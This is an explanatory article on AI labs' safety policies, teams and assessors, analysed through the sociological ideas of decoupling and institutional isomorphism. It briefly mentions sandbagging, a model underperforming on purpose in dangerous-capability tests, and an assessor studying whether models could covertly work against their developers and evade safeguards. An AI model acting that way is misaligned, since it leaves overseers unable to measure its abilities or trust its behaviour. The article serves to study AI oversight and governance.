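# Decoupling and institutional isomorphism in AI labs' formal safety structures

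## The labs' safety structures and the sociology used to study them

Decoupling and institutional isomorphism are ideas from the sociology of organizations that predate the AI industry by decades but are relevant to it. Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organization's formal rules and offices and what its people do, or between what they do and the purpose it is meant to serve. Institutional isomorphism is similarity in form among organizations that arises from a shared need to look legitimate to outsiders rather than from market competition.

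Labs are the companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had each published a document by December 2025 on how they test their models for severe dangers and what they do about the dangers they find. The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver. Their documents share much of their outline and vocabulary. The offices behind the documents are also similar, such as a team that tests for dangers or a committee of the board.

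Yet the twelve documents reveal very little about which decisions they changed, because the testing, the debate over the results and the final choice mostly happen inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to showing its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, but the public version may be redacted. The frontierrisk newsletter argues in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

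### Four kinds of structure

When asked about safety, a lab can point mostly to policies, teams, board-level bodies and outside assessors.

A frontier safety policy is a lab's published protocol for testing its models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. The oldest is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023. Anthropic has revised it eight times, most recently in July 2026.

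A safety team is a group of employees whose job is to find or reduce the dangers of their lab's own models. OpenAI's Preparedness team is a clear example. The company's first safety policy, from December 2023, provided for the team and for an advisory group to oversee safety measures, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an online catalogue of AI governance documents.

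At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions that executives make under its safety policy. Anthropic has a board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company consults on changes to its safety policy and which must approve its choice of external reviewers.

An outside assessor is an organization outside the lab that examines the lab's models or safeguards. Labs have hired outside assessors for years, usually to test a particular model. A newer kind, the embedded assessor, has continuing access to a lab's internal models, systems or staff. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations for this kind of work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards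 would catch them.

Outsiders can read a lab's safety policy, but what they can see of the safety team and committee is mainly their names and a line or two on their duties. The assessor is supposed to see more on outsiders' behalf, but the lab sets the terms. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak with, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

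### How a frontier safety policy works

Most of these policies follow the same four steps: name a danger, set a capability threshold, test the model, then apply safeguards or stop. However, METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve. The steps are clearest in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

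OpenAI first names three dangers it will track: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research, including its own improvement. A danger must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021. And it must either strike at once or be impossible to stop once it has begun.

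For each danger the lab then sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. A model's classification therefore depends heavily on how someone at OpenAI interprets words like "reasonably" and "many" in a given case.

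Testing comes next, and it is difficult because a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have that ability. An attacker might try harder than the tester did. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore has testers give the model extra tools and computing power, and sets "alert thresholds" meant to be triggered before the model reaches the dangerous level. A model may also do worse in a test than it would in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI proposes finding better ways to draw out the ability or making a cautious upper estimate of it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

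OpenAI's commitments depend on whether a model reaches the High or Critical threshold. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Executives can accept or reject its recommendations, and the board's committee oversees their decisions.

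OpenAI went through these steps partly in public in the summer of 2026. Astra, an unreleased model, did so well in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by using isolated test environments, tightening limits on network access, strengthening encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and pausing any activity with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. On August 18, the company repeated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra might meet the Critical threshold.

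"Safeguards" can also mean limiting who can use a model. In November OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted security specialists, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

These episodes are decent evidence that the ratings and the restrictions go together, but weaker evidence that the policy caused the restrictions. A company whose model can break into well-defended systems has other reasons to restrict it, including the risk of theft and lawsuits, and might have done much the same without a policy. To know whether the policy made a difference, one would need to know what OpenAI's executives wanted to do before the Safety Advisory Group gave its advice, which is information companies usually keep private.

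Two labs' policies can have the same four steps and still commit them to quite different things. The labs differ most on when they would stop developing or releasing a model. Google DeepMind allows itself to consider what other public models can already do, because releasing a model may add little risk if a rival's is as capable and has few protections. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It declines to promise the second set on its own, because a careful lab that pauses alone may only let careless ones take the lead. It does commit to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing.

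### Formal structure, practice and legitimacy

The sociologists' terms are easier to explain with a hospital than with a lab. Suppose a hospital has an infection-control committee, a written rule that staff wash their hands between patients, and a reporting line from the ward nurse to the committee. These are part of the hospital's formal structure, which consists of an organization's written policies, offices, teams, committees and reporting lines. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, call formal structure "a blueprint for activities". Practice is what people in the organization actually do, including how they make decisions and spend money. In the hospital, it includes whether a surgeon washes his hands between patients and what happens to a nurse who reports that he did not.

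The patient can observe almost none of the practice. She sees licensed doctors and a department of surgery, and she concludes that this is a real hospital. Legitimacy is the belief among outsiders and members that an organization is proper and deserves support, and much of it rests on signs like these. Meyer and Rowan note that the list of departments a hospital ought to have (surgery, internal medicine, obstetrics) exists before any particular hospital does. A hospital that left out surgery because its managers had found a better arrangement would have to justify the omission, even if its patients did well. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, conclude from Meyer and Rowan's work that an organization's reputation, and even its survival, can depend on structures that observers can see, whether or not those structures function, rather than on its results.

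When hospitals decide which departments to have, they follow the example of other hospitals and respond to the medical schools, insurers, licensing boards and patients' groups that deal with them. Together these form what sociologists call an organizational field, which consists of the organizations in one area that deal with and watch one another, along with their regulators, funders, suppliers and critics. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organizations in a highly structured field tend to become alike even though each is trying to deal rationally with its own problems.

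The sociological vocabulary applies fairly easily to an AI lab. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Safety Advisory Group and board committee are formal structure. Practice is what the company does, for example when a test result is ambiguous and a launch date is close. Legitimacy makes regulators, large customers and gifted researchers willing to deal with a company that describes its own products as potentially catastrophic.

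The labs' field is small, and some of its members have several roles. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. It now keeps a public index of the policies, *Published company policies*, where it also supplies illustrative drafts and offers to help labs that are exploring policies of their own. It is also one of the four assessors at OpenAI. California is part of the field too, with a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a culture that puts growth and speed above safety.

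### The view that structure exists for efficiency

For much of the twentieth century, the standard scholarly explanation of formal structure was the obvious one, that it helps people get work done. In the version that Meyer and Rowan set out, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, markets grow, work becomes more complicated, and organizations with clear offices and rules outcompete those without them because they coordinate the work better. Tolbert and Zucker recount that researchers in this tradition measured how features of organizations varied together and explained the results by efficiency. They reasoned that larger organizations had more specialized departments because specialization made them more efficient, and that specialization came with more administrators because specialists need coordinating. They assumed that competition would weed out organizations whose structure did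 not suit their work.

The argument also assumes that people follow the blueprint, and Meyer and Rowan thought the evidence was against this. Field researchers kept finding organizations in which staff broke rules and did not carry out decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure often fails to control the work, control cannot fully explain why formal structure is so widespread. Neo-institutional theory, which grew out of their article and DiMaggio and Powell's, adds a second explanation, legitimacy. Organizations adopt the structures that their society regards as rational and responsible, and they gain support by doing so whether or not the structures improve the work. Meyer and Rowan regarded the two explanations as partly compatible, and a committee could be both useful and good for appearances.

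A lab's organization chart doesn't show why it has a Preparedness team. The lab may have one because testing whether a model could help with bioweapons is difficult work that needs specialists, or because regulators, customers and its own staff expect a serious lab to have one.

The labs' safety structures look very similar, and how much an outsider can infer from this about what any one lab does depends a good deal on the reason for the similarity. If each lab worked on the same technical problem and arrived at the same sound solution, the similarity is reassuring. If outside pressure would lead careful and careless labs alike to adopt a policy, a team and a committee, then the presence of all three does not help an outsider tell which kind of lab it is.

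## Decoupling, or formal structure that does not govern practice

Meyer and Rowan gave the classic account of how a formal structure can exist without controlling the work it describes. In their view, this can happen without dishonesty, and the people involved may well be doing their best.

### Why organizations adopt rules that do not fit their work

The account starts from what Meyer and Rowan call rationalized myths. These are rules that define a social purpose, such as safety at work, as a technical problem and specify the proper way to solve it. They are myths because people take them for granted without checking whether that way works. Even an effective practice can become a myth in this sense when laws, schools and public opinion establish it as something every organization should do.

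Safety is one of Meyer and Rowan's examples. As concern about workplace hazards grew, companies needed safety rules, departments and programs to avoid looking negligent. They also needed No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforced them.

An organization that adopts the expected structures finds it easier to get loans, donations and investment, and its own members become more committed to it. It also gains some protection when things go wrong. For example, companies produce economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes, but managers can cite them after a plan fails as proof that they decided prudently. A lab whose model had helped a criminal could probably use its published testing protocol in the same way, even if the protocol had never changed a decision.

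Working by the rules causes problems. Some rules are expensive to follow. A bus company must run its required routes even when the buses are empty, and a university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige but gets less teaching for its money. Rules are also general, so a mandated curriculum may not suit the children in a particular classroom. And because the rules come from different sources, they contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan write that any number of people, from government officials to individual teachers, may say they decide what a school teaches.

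A hypothetical lab could have all of these problems. Its policy requires a month of tests that the sales staff regard as pure delay. The testers designed those tests for a chatbot, but the new model writes and runs its own programs. Legislators want the lab to publish the results, while its security staff want to keep them from attackers.

Meyer and Rowan consider four ways to resolve a conflict between an institutional rule and an organization's work, and find problems with each. The organization can refuse the rule, but it loses the support that came with it and must prove its worth some other way. It can follow the rule rigidly and shut out conflicting demands, but members and outsiders eventually lose patience with how badly it handles outside relations. It can admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, but it loses the legitimacy it wanted from the structure. Or it can promise reform,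 which concedes that the present structure is no good.

The alternative is decoupling, in which the organization keeps the rule on paper but lets people do what the work requires. Strictly enforcing the rule would only create a public record of how badly it fits the work. Meyer and Rowan draw a conclusion that is important for comparing labs: organizations in one industry tend to have similar formal structures, because those structures have common origins, but may differ widely in practice.

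### How the gap lasts

Decoupled organizations tend to avoid measuring the gap between their formal structure and their practice, because the results could embarrass them. Vague goals make this easier. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them. A hospital that promises treatment keeps its promise whenever a doctor follows accepted procedure, so it has little reason to dwell on its cure rate. Similarly, a lab that promises only to "evaluate" its models for biological danger can keep that promise with almost any test. A promise to withhold any model that scores above a stated level is much easier to break, so outsiders learn more when a lab keeps it.

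Managers also delegate work to professionals and rely on their licences or degrees instead of inspecting what they do. Meyer and Rowan observe that people can say the engineers will solve a problem without knowing who the engineers are or what they will do. Similarly, an executive who tells a journalist that the safety team is handling a risk may not know who is working on it or how.

Inspection continues, but often as a ceremony. A serious inspection implies that someone might be incompetent or dishonest, which hurts morale inside the organization and confidence outside it. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government offices often help keep inspection light by accepting an organization's credentials and stated goals at face value, partly because this keeps the relationship more stable than constant checking would.

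Meyer and Rowan call the attitude behind decoupling the logic of confidence and good faith. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly and tactfully overlooks signs to the contrary. The assumption is often right, because committed staff coordinate informally, sometimes against the rules, to keep the work running. For example, surgeons may still wash their hands in a hospital whose infection-control committee never meets, because they would be ashamed not to.

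For this reason Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse than others. They even suggest that good faith may make such organizations more effective in the long run. So an outsider who learns that a lab's policy does not govern its decisions does not yet know how dangerous the lab is, because its engineers may be more careful than the policy requires or much less careful.

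### Which of the conditions labs meet

Meyer and Rowan expect some organizations to decouple more than others. At one end of the range they describe are producers that use well-understood methods to make something buyers can judge. Inefficient producers fail, so structure stays close to the work. At the other end are organizations with uncertain methods and output that is hard to appraise, such as schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units. A high school graduate, for example, is harder to discredit than a car, which a customer or a government can inspect. These organizations survive on other people's confidence.

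What an organization offers, and how people judge it, can also change over time. American schools once gave specific training that people judged by its efficiency, and later offered vaguer services that people judge by certificates.

A lab seems to combine work that outsiders can readily evaluate with work that they can't. Customers can try its models, compare them with a rival's and leave, so its sales targets and release schedules probably govern what people do. Nobody can appraise its safety in this way. The absence of a disaster doesn't show that a safety team did its job well, because the model may have been too weak to do harm or the lab may have been lucky. Google DeepMind concedes that the methods are uncertain too. If Meyer and Rowan's reasoning is right, a lab's safety structures should govern practice less than its commercial ones do.

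The same reasoning implies that a lab's rules on cyberattack should constrain it more than its rules on biological weapons. Testers can watch a model try to break into a practice network and see fairly clearly whether it succeeded, but they cannot let a novice try to make a real pathogen with the model's help. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra fit this, but they are one episode at one lab.

Labs fit the theory less well in another respect. Decoupling can last in schools and hospitals because outsiders avoid inspecting them closely, but some of the outsiders who deal with labs, such as California's attorney general and the assessors at OpenAI, are examining them quite closely. This should make decoupling somewhat harder to sustain. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in their research review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, report that companies are less likely to decouple a practice if they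 depend on people who value it highly. Decoupling is more common where an organization distrusts whoever is demanding the practice or doubts that the practice works. They also cite a case study in which employees refused to go along with decoupling that took them too far from their professional role, as safety researchers at a lab might well do.

People who demand a rule do not always care much whether anyone follows it. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) point out in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that theorists of decoupling normally assume policymakers want their policies followed. A legislator who mainly wants credit for acting may be content with a policy that exists only on paper.

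### Policy–practice and means–ends decoupling

Meyer and Rowan mostly had in mind organizations that don't follow their own rules. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this from a gap that can remain even when everyone follows the rules.

In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a rule but does not carry it out, or carries it out without any effect on its decisions. In means–ends decoupling, the organization carries out the rule, but there is little reason to think the rule achieves its purpose. A hospital has policy–practice decoupling if its staff ignore the handwashing rule, and means–ends decoupling if they wash faithfully with a soap that does not kill the germs in question.

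Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling is now more common and more consequential than policy–practice decoupling, and that researchers' focus on broken rules has obscured it. They think organizations face growing pressure to follow their own policies, and that the resulting monitoring has drawbacks.

Not everyone is comfortable with extending "decoupling" to rules that are followed but don't work. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call the gap between policy and practice the "classic" notion. Meyer and Rowan's organizations decouple to avoid the burden of a rule, and an organization that faithfully follows a useless rule still bears that burden. But Meyer and Rowan's article already contains the broader idea. They write that a sick worker must see a doctor who uses accepted procedures, and that whether the treatment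 works matters less. The broader usage is also more helpful for labs, because a useless test protects nobody even when a lab carries it out.

An investigator can find policy–practice decoupling by comparing the rule with records of what people did. Finding means–ends decoupling requires knowing what would achieve the rule's purpose. This is harder for an AI lab than for a hospital, which can count infections, because a lab cannot count the pandemics it has averted and its staff may not know whether their tests measure the right thing.

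### Faking it, muddling through and aspirational talk

Decoupling can be deliberate or unintentional. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied this at 17 multinational companies that had adopted policies on corporate social responsibility. They grouped the companies in twos and threes by industry and size, so that each group had at least one company that carried out its policy and one that did so poorly or unevenly. They then conducted 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions.

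On paper, the companies were nearly identical. All of them had ethical codes and reported their social and environmental performance under the same international guidelines, at least in part. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members promise to follow responsible practices, but the Compact does not certify that they do. The one company that had not joined was among those that carried out their policies well.

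Three companies had formal structures for social responsibility that did not govern what they did. In their industries, outsiders had trouble seeing what companies did, and executives thought of social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk and cost rather than to win business. In all three, the unit in charge of it was part of communications or corporate relations. At one, an extractive company, the compliance executive wanted colleagues to take safety and the environment more seriously but said that such concerns were "out of scope" because the bottom line was strictly financial.

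Three others were muddling through. Outsiders disagreed among themselves about what the company owed society, as did its managers, and local units acted independently. This happened even in industries where it was hard to hide anything. Headquarters had not set out to deceive anyone and sometimes knew less than its critics did. An environmental campaigner who had visited one technology company's factories in China said that even headquarters staff lacked enough information about conditions there. Local managers may have acted deliberately, but the company's leaders had not chosen what they did.

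Secrecy alone did not produce decoupling. Two of the companies sold food and drink, an industry where outsiders found practice especially hard to see. One only pretended to follow its policy, while the other carried its policy out, apparently because its executives saw business opportunities in earning the trust of suppliers and communities. At other companies, agreement among managers seemed to lead them to carry out their policies, although at one the managers agreed on a narrow view of their duties and did little.

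The study covers only seventeen companies, and Crilly and colleagues acknowledge that they would need data over time to establish causes. Their two patterns also leave a good part of the decoupling unexplained. Still, the study offers some idea of what to look for inside a lab, such as whether the safety team answers to the people who write press releases, whether executives see safety as more than a way to avoid trouble, and whether they agree on what the policy is for. Labs work in secret and face outsiders who want incompatible things from them, so either pattern could arise. The remedy would differ, since publicity may shame a company that is only pretending to follow its policy but does little for one whose managers can't agree on what to do.

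A gap between words and deeds may be useful. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argue that companies can improve by announcing ideals they do not yet live up to. They treat talk as a kind of action, which can change what people later expect and do. A lab's published capability threshold could work this way if an employee cites it when arguing with an executive about a launch.

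The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Emerald Publishing describes interviews that the researcher Lisa Koep held with social-responsibility professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States. One of them called public statements a "commitment device", but people who work on such programs have an interest in believing that the statements matter. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, describes how talk can also backfire when a company's rhetoric attracts scrutiny from its own members, who then disengage if the company just keeps repeating it. An outsider can't tell from a lab's announcement whether the lab's practices will come to match it, and has to check later whether the gap has shrunk.

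### Gaps that are not decoupling

Loose coupling, a slightly earlier idea, is one of several things that can be mistaken for decoupling. Weick (1976), in *Educational Organizations as Loosely Coupled Systems*, proposed that the parts of an organization are often loosely linked, rather than tightly linked as usually assumed. Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain that Meyer and Rowan took up this general idea and used "decoupling" specifically for a disconnect between structure and practice. A lab's safety and product teams can be loosely coupled, in that either can reorganize without disturbing the other. But the lab's policy is not decoupled if a bad test result still reliably stops a release.

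Unlike fraud, decoupling does not require anyone to deceive on purpose. Scholars differ somewhat on how close the two are. Boxenbaum and Jonsson read Meyer and Rowan as describing a conscious disconnect, and add that an organization that decouples must avoid close inspection or risk exposure as a fraud. Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that such organizations inspire "in no way fraudulent". Both descriptions could be true of different people in the same organization. An executive may know that nobody runs the tests, while the employee who writes the public report sincerely believes in them.

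Failed implementation is harder to distinguish from decoupling, because the two look the same at any one time. One bank in the study by Crilly and colleagues adopted its policy only in 2004, later than the other companies, and had a mediocre record when it was studied. Later ratings suggested that it was catching up. Decoupling is a lasting gap between policy and practice, so it is too early to call a lab decoupled if it published a policy last spring and has not yet hired its testers. Delay becomes a poor explanation if the lab still has no testers three years later.

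An organization can also openly revise a rule, as Anthropic did in 2026. This is not decoupling, since practice may match the new rule perfectly. But a lab that changes a rule whenever following it would require a sacrifice will never break the rule or be constrained by it. Coupling, the degree to which a structure constrains practice, can therefore be very low even when practice matches the rules.

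### Four invented labs

Suppose four labs publish the same rule. Before releasing a model, each lab will test whether the model can give a novice serious help in making a dangerous pathogen. If the model scores above a stated threshold, the lab will hold it back until safeguards are in place.

Lab A never runs the test, which is the simplest form of policy–practice decoupling. Its executives may never have meant to pay for testing, or three teams may each have thought another was doing it. Outsiders may see only that no results appear, and they would see the same if a lab tested diligently but kept its results confidential.

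Lab B runs the test, finds that its model is above the threshold, and releases it on schedule without the safeguards. This too is policy–practice decoupling, because the rule has no effect on the decision. It is harder to detect than Lab A's, since a visitor would find testers doing real work. If Lab B's models had always scored below the threshold, even a visitor with full access could not have distinguished it from a lab that would follow the rule, because the rule would never have required Lab B to do anything it didn't already want to do.

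Lab C follows its rule exactly, but its test asks written questions about biology, while the main obstacle for a novice is skill at the laboratory bench. The result may therefore not show how much help a model would give. This is means–ends decoupling, and an auditor who checked only for compliance would find no fault with Lab C. Its staff may be the most sincere of the four labs. If experts had good reason to trust the test when the lab adopted it, the lab made an honest mistake. That mistake becomes decoupling if the lab keeps using the test after the reason no longer holds.

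Lab D expects its next model to score above the threshold, so two weeks before the test it publishes a new version of the rule with a higher threshold. The model passes and the lab releases it. Neither kind of decoupling has clearly occurred, because Lab D followed the rule in force on the day of the test, and the new threshold may indicate danger as well as the old one did. But the old rule constrained Lab D no more than it constrained Lab A.

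Lab D at least acted in public, so anyone can compare the two versions and ask what the lab learned in between. Its case would be stronger if it had written down its reasons before it knew how the model was likely to score, or if it had also tightened another rule against its own interest.

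## Isomorphism, or why organizations in one field become alike

Meyer and Rowan expected organizations in one industry to have similar formal structures, but they were more interested in what went on behind those structures. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked how organizations become similar. Their article is the most cited in the history of the *American Sociological Review*, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, and most later research on the subject uses their terms.

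The iron cage is Max Weber's image for a world in which bureaucracy has become inescapable. DiMaggio and Powell observed that large companies and governments had become bureaucratic long ago, yet organizations were still growing more alike. They concluded that the pressure to become alike now came mostly from the state and the professions rather than from the market competition Weber had emphasized.

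### How a field forms and why its members converge

DiMaggio and Powell describe an organizational field as forming over time, as its future members deal with one another more often. Some come to dominate, and others form alliances. Each has more information about the rest to keep up with, and eventually they see themselves as engaged in a common enterprise. Members tend to vary widely at the start. American college textbook publishing, for example, began with many kinds of firm and ended up with two, the large generalist and the small specialist.

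Organizations can become alike without anyone wanting them to. Suppose one hospital appoints a patient advocate to deal with a flood of complaints, and the complaints fall. A neighboring hospital with the same problem does the same. Then an insurer begins asking hospitals whether they have an advocate, and a professional society offers a course for advocates. The last hospital in the region gets few complaints, but its director appoints an advocate anyway because that is less trouble than explaining why the hospital doesn't have one. Every director made a sensible decision, and the hospitals now all have the same office. DiMaggio and Powell think this sequence is common. Early adopters usually want to improve their performance, but past some point adoption does more for an organization's legitimacy than for its performance.

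Organizations can also become alike through competitive isomorphism, in which market competition rewards the efficient ones and the others imitate them or fail. Bakeries in a town show competitive isomorphism if they all buy the same oven because it burns less gas, and institutional isomorphism if they all hire consultants to write mission statements because their banks like to see them. DiMaggio and Powell accept that competition explains a good deal where markets are open and may explain why the first organizations adopt a new practice. They doubt that it explains most of the similarity among modern organizations, many of which also compete for political influence and social approval.

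Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, point out that a researcher can study competitive isomorphism by looking only at an industry and its customers, but must look at the whole field to study institutional isomorphism, including regulators and professional bodies that sell nothing in the market.

### Coercive pressure

Coercive pressure on an organization comes from the other organizations it depends on and from society's expectations. The plainest form is law, as when a manufacturer installs pollution controls because the regulator would otherwise fine it.

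Organizations can also come under this pressure without being ordered to change. DiMaggio and Powell cite neighborhood associations committed to letting all their members take part in decisions. The associations needed money from hierarchical donor organizations, which found it easier to deal with other hierarchies, so the associations developed hierarchies too.

DiMaggio and Powell derive hypotheses about dependence from cases like this. They predict that the more an organization depends on another, the more it will resemble that organization, especially if it has few alternative sources of support. They also expect a field to be more uniform if its members all rely on one source of money, or on several similar ones, and if they deal often with the state.

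### Mimetic pressure

Mimetic pressure is the pressure to imitate other organizations when managers are uncertain what to do, which may be because they don't understand a technology well or their organization's goals are vague. Copying an organization that seems to be doing well takes less work than finding their own answer, and is easier to defend if things go wrong. Managers sometimes copy on purpose, often with a consultant's help, but employees who change jobs can also bring an organizational model with them.

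One of DiMaggio and Powell's examples is a public television station that reorganized itself into divisions on the advice of consultants. The new structure duplicated some services, and the station's executives doubted that it was more efficient. But they believed that the companies they dealt with would see the change as a sign that a sleepy nonprofit was becoming businesslike. Imitating other organizations can therefore also be a way to seek approval.

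DiMaggio and Powell expect an organization to imitate others more when the link between its means and ends is uncertain and when its goals are ambiguous. Both conditions seem to hold for a lab's safety work. They also expect a field to converge faster when it has few visible organizational models, and they expect organizations to imitate those they perceive as successful. Those perceptions can be wrong, and imitators may copy a company's committees when it actually prospered because of its patents.

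### Normative pressure

Normative pressure comes from the professions. DiMaggio and Powell describe professionalization as an occupation's collective effort to define how its members should work and who may join. Universities give future members the same training, and professional associations keep them in touch afterwards. Employers make organizations further alike by hiring from the same few schools and companies.

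Imagine two hospitals that have never had any contact. Each hires an infection-control nurse, and the two nurses, who took similar courses and read the same journal, set up almost identical committees. No regulator intervened; the nurses believe that this is how to do the job, so they will probably object if the committee never meets. Structures that arrive this way may therefore be harder to decouple than those a hospital adopts to satisfy an insurer, though DiMaggio and Powell's argument is about similarity and does not settle this question.

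They hypothesize that an organization will be more like others in its field if it relies heavily on academic credentials when hiring, and if its managers are active in trade and professional associations. The more professionalized the field, the more alike its members should become.

DiMaggio and Powell warned that the three pressures often overlap in real cases. For example, a government may exert both coercive and normative pressure by requiring hospitals to perform a task and specifying which profession must perform it. Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, applies "normative" to pressures from the state as well as those that arise inside an organization, so different studies could classify the same law differently. All three pressures can make organizations alike without any evidence that the shared structure improves their work.

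### Civil-service reform in American cities

*Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1983) is the best-known test of the idea that organizations' motives for adopting a structure change as it spreads. In the late nineteenth century, many American mayors gave city jobs to their political supporters. Reformers wanted cities to hire by examination instead, and to protect employees from dismissal when a new mayor took office. The paper tracks cities' adoption of these civil-service procedures between 1880 and 1935.

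Tolbert and Zucker compared states that required their cities to adopt the procedures with states that left the choice to the cities. Reform spread quickly where the state required it, passing directly from the state to each city, and gradually elsewhere.

Tolbert and Zucker tested whether a city's characteristics, such as its size and the makeup of its population, predicted adoption among cities that had a choice. They used these characteristics as proxies for local need, since some cities had worse trouble with patronage than others. The characteristics predicted adoption fairly well before about 1915, but later stopped predicting it. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were trying to solve problems in their own administrations, while late adopters were conforming to a general view of how a city should be run.

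The pattern fits the idea that cities began adopting reform for legitimacy rather than need, but Tolbert and Zucker inferred this from the weakening of the need-based explanation and did not measure legitimacy directly. At least two other explanations could account for the same result. Reform may have become cheaper once other cities had worked out the examinations and trained people to run them, making it worthwhile even where patronage was mild. The cities that had still not adopted reform by 1915 were also an unusual group, because those with the most obvious reasons to adopt it had already done so. The comparison between states is somewhat stronger evidence, although states that passed such laws may have differed from the others in ways that would have sped up reform anyway.

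The study also covered only adoption, so it doesn't show whether late adopters followed the procedures. A city that introduced examinations mainly to look modern may still have given the jobs to whoever scored highest.

### How well the evidence supports the theory

Researchers have tested DiMaggio and Powell's hypotheses many times. In 1999 the sociologists Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein reviewed how scholars had used the article and found that they focused far more on mimetic pressure than on the other two. Of the 26 articles that tried to measure the pressures and test their effects, only two measured all three.

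The usual measure of mimicry is weak. Researchers count how many organizations in a field have already adopted a practice and check whether a higher count makes the next adoption more likely. But the count would also rise if a regulator were pressing organizations to adopt the practice, if a profession were teaching it, or if it worked and managers were gradually finding out. A study that measures only the count can't distinguish these causes from mimicry, so it assumes its conclusion if it attributes the adoptions to mimicry.

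Measured effects are also modest. Heugens and Lander (2009) pooled earlier studies in *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* and judged the influence of social structure on organizations to be weak. Their 2007 working paper, which reports an earlier version of the analysis, combined 234 estimates from 51 studies. Similarity among organizations had an average correlation of 0.07 with coercive pressure, 0.09 with mimetic pressure and 0.10 with normative pressure, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that each pressure accounts for about 1 percent or less of the variation in similarity.

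Most of these estimates concern what organizations do, such as which markets they enter. For structural features, which are closer to a lab's committees and offices, the averages were 0.02 for coercive, 0.09 for mimetic and 0.07 for normative pressure. These averages rest on a total of 25 estimates, and the normative average is too imprecise to rule out zero.

Some of DiMaggio and Powell's hypotheses did better than others:

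| Pressure and how researchers measured it | Kind of similarity | Average correlation | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive: dependence on others for resources | Policies and strategy | 0.21 | 29 |
| Coercive: dependence on others for resources | Structure | 0.00 | 8 |
| Mimetic: copying what many others do | Policies and strategy | 0.08 | 44 |
| Mimetic: copying large or successful organizations | Policies and strategy | 0.07 | 28 |
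| Mimetic: copying what worked for others | Policies and strategy | 0.01 | 10 |
| Normative: formal credentials | Policies and strategy | 0.31 | 7 |
| Normative: professional and business networks | Policies and strategy | 0.08 | 28 |

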